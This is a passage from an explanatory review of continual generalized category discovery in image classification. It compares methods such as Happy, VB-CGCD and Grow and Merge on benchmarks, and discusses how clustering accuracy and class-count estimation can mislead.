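Here gᵢ is the group of item i, yᵢ is its true class, M is the number of items and p is a one-to-one matching of groups to classes. The bracket is 1 if its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

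Suppose the camera sorts three foxes, two badgers and a hedgehog as follows.

| | Foxes | Badgers | Hedgehogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

There are six possible matchings. The best one pairs group 1 with foxes, group 2 with hedgehogs and group 3 with badgers. It gets four of the six animals right, or 67 per cent, and no other matching gets more than three. Group 2 is paired with hedgehogs, although it contains only a fox, because group 1 is already paired with foxes. Purity, the measure from the welding study, lets two groups share a class, so it would give 83 per cent.

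The matching uses the true labels, which the camera does not have. Its owner sees only three numbered groups, and somebody has to look at each of them to learn that group 1 shows foxes. Choosing the best matching afterwards also raises the scores of poor groupings. With two groups and two classes, the score cannot fall below 50 per cent, because if fewer than half the answers are right, swapping the two names makes more than half of them right.

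The same swap can hide mistakes on old classes. *Happy* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) matches all classes at once, including those that had names from the start. If the camera began to label every cat a dog and every dog a cat, this matching would swap the labels back and count no errors. *Freeze and Cluster* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for discovered classes. It matches the groups once, right after the batch in which they appear, and keeps that matching in all later tests.

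### What Grow and Merge achieved

The main test of Grow and Merge used three batches of only new classes. The table compares Grow and Merge with AutoNovel, a method for finding new classes that has no protection against forgetting. It shows forgetting as the largest drop in accuracy on the known classes, in percentage points, and accuracy on the new classes after the last batch, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, forgetting | CIFAR-100, new classes | ImageNet-100, forgetting | ImageNet-100, new classes |
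|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNovel, batch after batch | 66.8 | 29.7 | 63.0 | 5.8 |
| AutoNovel with distillation | 23.9 | 27.8 | 61.3 | 7.6 |
| Grow and Merge | 9.9 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| AutoNovel, all data at once | 5.1 | 42.3 | 6.8 | 34.2 |

Grow and Merge performs fairly close to a method given all the data at once, but it still puts almost two thirds of the new CIFAR-100 photographs in the wrong group. Removing any of its safeguards increased forgetting on CIFAR-100, from 9.9 points to 15.8 without distillation, 17.7 without averaging and 33.5 with a single branch.

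When the batches also contained old classes, accuracy on the new classes was 30.6 per cent. It dropped to 10.6 per cent when Zhang and colleagues left out the first step, which separates photographs of new classes from those of old ones. In batches with only old classes, the unlabelled photographs served as extra training data and raised accuracy by 23.7 points.

### From pure collections to mixed batches

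The approach grew out of novel class discovery, in which a system trained on labelled classes sorts unlabelled images of other classes into groups. Joseph, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Class Discovery without Forgetting*, trace novel class discovery to methods that learned from labelled pairs whether two images show the same class, then applied this to unlabelled pairs. Three conditions made the task easier for such systems. They could train on the labelled and unlabelled images together. Most could assume that every unlabelled image showed a new class. At test time, they were told whether an image came from a labelled class or a discovered one, much as a task-incremental learner is told which group of classes an image belongs to.

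Joseph and colleagues removed the labelled images and the test-time hint. To prevent forgetting, their method generates feature vectors for the old classes. For an old class such as "dog", it starts from random numbers, adjusts them until the old output layer gives "dog" a high score, and mixes the result with the stored mean of the real dog features. Training then replays these vectors alongside the new images. *Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery* (Roy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also used stored class means, together with distillation, and trained one classifier for old and new classes.

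Both groups still kept old classes out of the unlabelled images. *Learning Semi-supervised Gaussian Mixture Models for Generalized Category Discovery* (Zhao, Wen and Han, 2023) addresses the mixed case, where some unlabelled images belong to labelled classes, but all the images are available at once. In continual generalized category discovery, the mixed images arrive in a sequence of batches, and most of the recent competition is in this setting.

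### Three ways to count the new classes

Many methods are given the number of new classes. *Large-scale Pre-trained Models are Surprisingly Strong in Incremental Novel Class Discovery* (2023) explicitly assumes the number is known at every step, as earlier work does. Joseph and colleagues' method also depends on it, because the method spreads each set of training images evenly over the new classes.

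Grow and Merge can estimate the number of new classes using its stored photographs. It mixes them with the new batch, clusters the mix several times with a different number of clusters each time, and keeps the number that groups the stored photographs most accurately. Using the estimate instead of the true number lowered accuracy on new classes by at most 2.5 points.

Freeze and Cluster learns from the labelled classes how far apart two classes usually are. It first sorts their images into three times as many clusters as there are classes, then repeatedly merges the closest pair until there is one cluster per class. The smallest distance left between two clusters becomes the threshold. For a new batch, the method again starts with too many clusters and merges them until no two are closer than the threshold.

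| Collection | True number per batch | Average estimate | Accuracy, number given | Accuracy, number estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 50 | 68 | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Cars | 49 | 70 | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 50 | 70 | 39.5% | 36.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 21 | 73.7% | 67.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small losses to the way groups are matched to classes. Surplus groups are not matched to any class, so their images count as errors, but most of these groups are small. The largest loss was on Tiny ImageNet, where the estimate was best. The average of 21 may combine batches with far too many groups and batches with too few, and a missing group causes a larger loss than a surplus one because a whole class goes unmatched.

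A third option is the silhouette score, which needs neither stored photographs nor labels. For each item, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. As in ECSMiner's test for new classes, the item scores

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose three badgers have shoulder heights of 26, 27 and 28 cm, and three foxes 36, 37 and 38 cm. With two clusters, the average score is 0.87. Giving the smallest fox its own cluster, where it scores zero by convention, lowers the average to 0.51, so the method selects two clusters.

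### New animals that vanish into old classes

Ma and colleagues, whose method is also called Happy, set up the test that most later work uses. Half of the classes have labels, and the rest arrive in five batches. On CIFAR-100, each batch contains 400 images of each of ten new classes and 25 of each class seen before. All methods start from the same network, pretrained without labels, and store no old images.

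They found that ordinary self-training rarely identifies new classes. It scored 58.7 per cent on old classes and 2.0 per cent on new ones, averaged over the five batches. The network had learned the old classes from labels and was far more confident about them, so it kept assigning new images to them.

Happy has two remedies for this. It clusters each batch and uses the cluster centres least like any old class as the starting weights for the new ones. It then adds a term to the training error that treats all old classes as one block and all new classes as another:

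P_old log P_old + P_new log P_new

P_old and P_new are the average probabilities the network gives to the old and new blocks. The term is lowest when both are one half, so training cannot push the new block towards zero. This term, combined with further measures against forgetting, raised the averages to 71.8 per cent on old classes and 51.4 per cent on new ones. Surprisingly, replacing the even split with the true shares of old and new images made the results worse.

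Happy protects old classes by drawing artificial feature vectors around their stored means. It draws more of them for classes whose means are similar to those of other classes, because those are the easiest to confuse.

### One bell curve per class

*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Dai and Chauhan, 2025) reports much higher scores with VB-CGCD. This method trains the feature extractor on the labelled classes and then freezes it. It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, as in discriminant analysis. It processes each batch in four steps.

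1. It clusters the images and fits a provisional bell curve to each new cluster.
2. It reclassifies all the images in the batch using the old and provisional curves together, which returns many misplaced cats and dogs to their own classes.
3. It fits the new curves again.
4. It stops fitting once the new curves are about as wide as the old ones.

The last step matters because distance to a class is measured in units of that class's width. Suppose a photograph lies 4 units from the dog mean and 6 from the fox mean. If the dog curve is 2 units wide and the fox curve is 4, the photograph is 2 widths from "dog" but only 1.5 from "fox", so the camera labels it a fox. Without the stopping rule, forgetting on CIFAR-100 rose from 6.9 to 15.8 points.

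Separate covariances did badly in an earlier section because a few hundred images are too few to estimate so many numbers. VB-CGCD avoids this problem by using variational inference, which starts from a standard round Gaussian and adjusts it gradually, so outliers have little influence. Calculating the covariances directly instead lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.2 to 68.9 per cent.

The table shows percentage accuracy after the fifth batch, with the number of new classes given. "Old" includes classes discovered in earlier batches. *PromptCCD* (2024) steers a pretrained network with learned prompts, which it organises as a Gaussian mixture.

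| Method | CIFAR-100, old | CIFAR-100, new | ImageNet-100, old | ImageNet-100, new | Birds, old | Birds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow and Merge | 54.7 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 30.1 |
| PromptCCD | 55.6 | 54.5 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Happy | 62.0 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 33.7 |
| VB-CGCD | 81.8 | 75.7 | 88.1 | 80.4 | 67.8 | 54.4 |

These figures come from Dai and Chauhan and may understate Happy's accuracy on the birds. Ma and colleagues report 49.5 per cent for Happy on new birds, which would cut VB-CGCD's lead there from 21 points to 5. The two papers report nearly the same results for Happy on CIFAR-100, so VB-CGCD's lead on that dataset looks solid. VB-CGCD also led when only ten CIFAR-100 classes had labels and the other 90 arrived in nine batches, with a final accuracy of 74.7 per cent compared with 36.2 for Happy.

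Freezing the extractor probably accounts for part of the success. In *Freeze and Cluster*, Zhang and colleagues kept training pretrained networks on successive unlabelled batches and measured the quality of the features after each one. The features improved when the whole network was trained with true labels, but stayed the same or got worse with self-made labels, and they worsened more when more of the network could change. However, the batches contained only new classes.

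*Decouple Your Discovery and Memory in Continual Generalized Category Discovery* finds that most methods protect old classes so much that they discover new ones less accurately. Dai and Chauhan's measurements on the birds fit this. Happy lost 3.2 points on the labelled classes, while a reference run with labels for everything lost 5.1. Every added class causes some loss, so a method that loses less than the reference has probably learned too little about the new classes. Happy averaged 35.3 per cent on the new classes, against 79.7 in the reference run.

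### When the number is not given

Happy and VB-CGCD have also been run using the silhouette score to estimate the number of new classes. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the five CIFAR-100 batches.

| Method | Number of new classes | All | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | given | 69.0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Happy | estimated | 68.8 | 72.4 | 45.7 |
| VB-CGCD | given | 84.4 | 85.2 | 79.1 |
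| VB-CGCD | estimated | 77.2 | 79.9 | 60.3 |

VB-CGCD stays ahead but loses almost 19 points on new classes. The overall figure reflects only part of this loss, because by the last batch only ten of the 100 classes in the test are new. The loss also varies widely between collections. Final accuracy hardly changed on Tiny ImageNet, but on the birds, accuracy on the last batch of new species fell from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent. Each new species there has only 25 training images, which makes both the clusters and their number harder to determine. A camera that has just started to photograph foxes would have a similar problem.

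The benchmark is easier than the garden in other respects. New classes make up 76 per cent of the first CIFAR-100 batch and 64 per cent of the last, while new animals may be far rarer in a garden.

On-the-fly category discovery requires a method to categorize each image as it arrives instead of in batches. Existing methods typically turn an image's features into a short code and treat each distinct code as a category. A code of 12 binary digits allows 4,096 categories, and two photographs of the same fox are put in different categories if their codes differ by a single digit. *Adaptive Gaussian Expansion for On-the-fly Category Discovery* reports that these methods severely overestimate the number of classes.

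### Newer methods and an inconsistent column

Two methods from 2026 build on Happy's test. *GOAL* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives every class a vertex of a fixed simplex frame. Labelled classes get their vertices at the start. In each batch, the method clusters the images it is most confident about and pulls each cluster towards an unused vertex. The frame is built for the total number of classes, including those in future batches.

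*Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (Xiong, Lai and Wang, 2026) addresses images that could belong to more than one class. If a photograph has a probability of 0.40 for "fox" and 0.38 for "badger", forcing a choice may teach the network a mistake that it cannot correct later. The method instead assigns the photograph to a temporary virtual class. Training then pushes the photograph away from classes such as cat and dog without deciding between fox and badger.

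After five batches of CIFAR-100, overall accuracy was 61.5 per cent for GOAL and 61.3 for the virtual classes, compared with 60.0 for Happy. Neither paper compares its method with VB-CGCD, which had reached 81.2 a year earlier.

Only the overall scores are safe to compare across these papers, because the separate scores for old and new classes don't always use the same definition of "old". Han and colleagues report that GOAL forgets 16.1 points less than Happy on average. But their figures add up only if "old" means the labelled classes alone for GOAL, while for Happy it also includes the harder classes discovered along the way. On the labelled classes of CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues report a loss of 11.2 points for Happy, slightly less than GOAL's 11.8. Xiong and colleagues switch between the two definitions from one batch to the next in their tables.

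### Species, sex or pose

Joseph and colleagues introduce their problem with photographs of unfamiliar birds that seem to fall naturally into two categories, but the same birds can be divided into two categories in several ways. For example, eight photographs of chaffinches and bullfinches might show two males and two females of each species, with one bird in each pair perched and the other in flight. Sorting the photographs by any one of species, sex or pose would give two groups of four.

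If the benchmark's labels are species, a perfect grouping by sex or by pose scores 50 per cent, the lowest score possible with two groups. Clustering accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a method that found a different but sensible pattern from one that found nothing. This may matter for the car photographs in *Freeze and Cluster*, where accuracy on new car models was only 22.7 per cent even with the number of classes given. Car photographs also differ in colour and camera angle, and a group of red cars seen from the left would count mostly as errors.

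Specifying the number of classes does not determine the right grouping either, although it rules out some options. A method set to find four groups could divide the finches by species and sex, by species and pose, or by sex and pose. The silhouette score is highest for the grouping that is most clearly separated in the feature space. If the males are much more colourful than the females, that may well be the grouping by sex.

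Labelled classes are a better guide because they show which differences separate one class from another. A network that has learned from labels to put male and female sparrows in one class may also ignore sex in finches. In *Freeze and Cluster*, training the extractor on the labelled classes raised accuracy on new classes from 42.6 to 54.9 per cent for birds and from 9.8 to 21.6 per cent for cars. Some of the gain may come from features that suit birds or cars better in general.

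The guidance weakens when conditions change. *Beyond the Static World* studies category discovery in streams whose images come from different and shifting sources. The garden camera's first night-time photographs might form one tight cluster containing cats, dogs and foxes.

Labels for cats and dogs also don't determine how finely to divide the new animals. An owner who wants to know which kinds of animal visit the garden needs one class for all foxes, but would need a class for each fox to find out whether the same one comes back every night. The photographs alone don't show which division the camera should learn.
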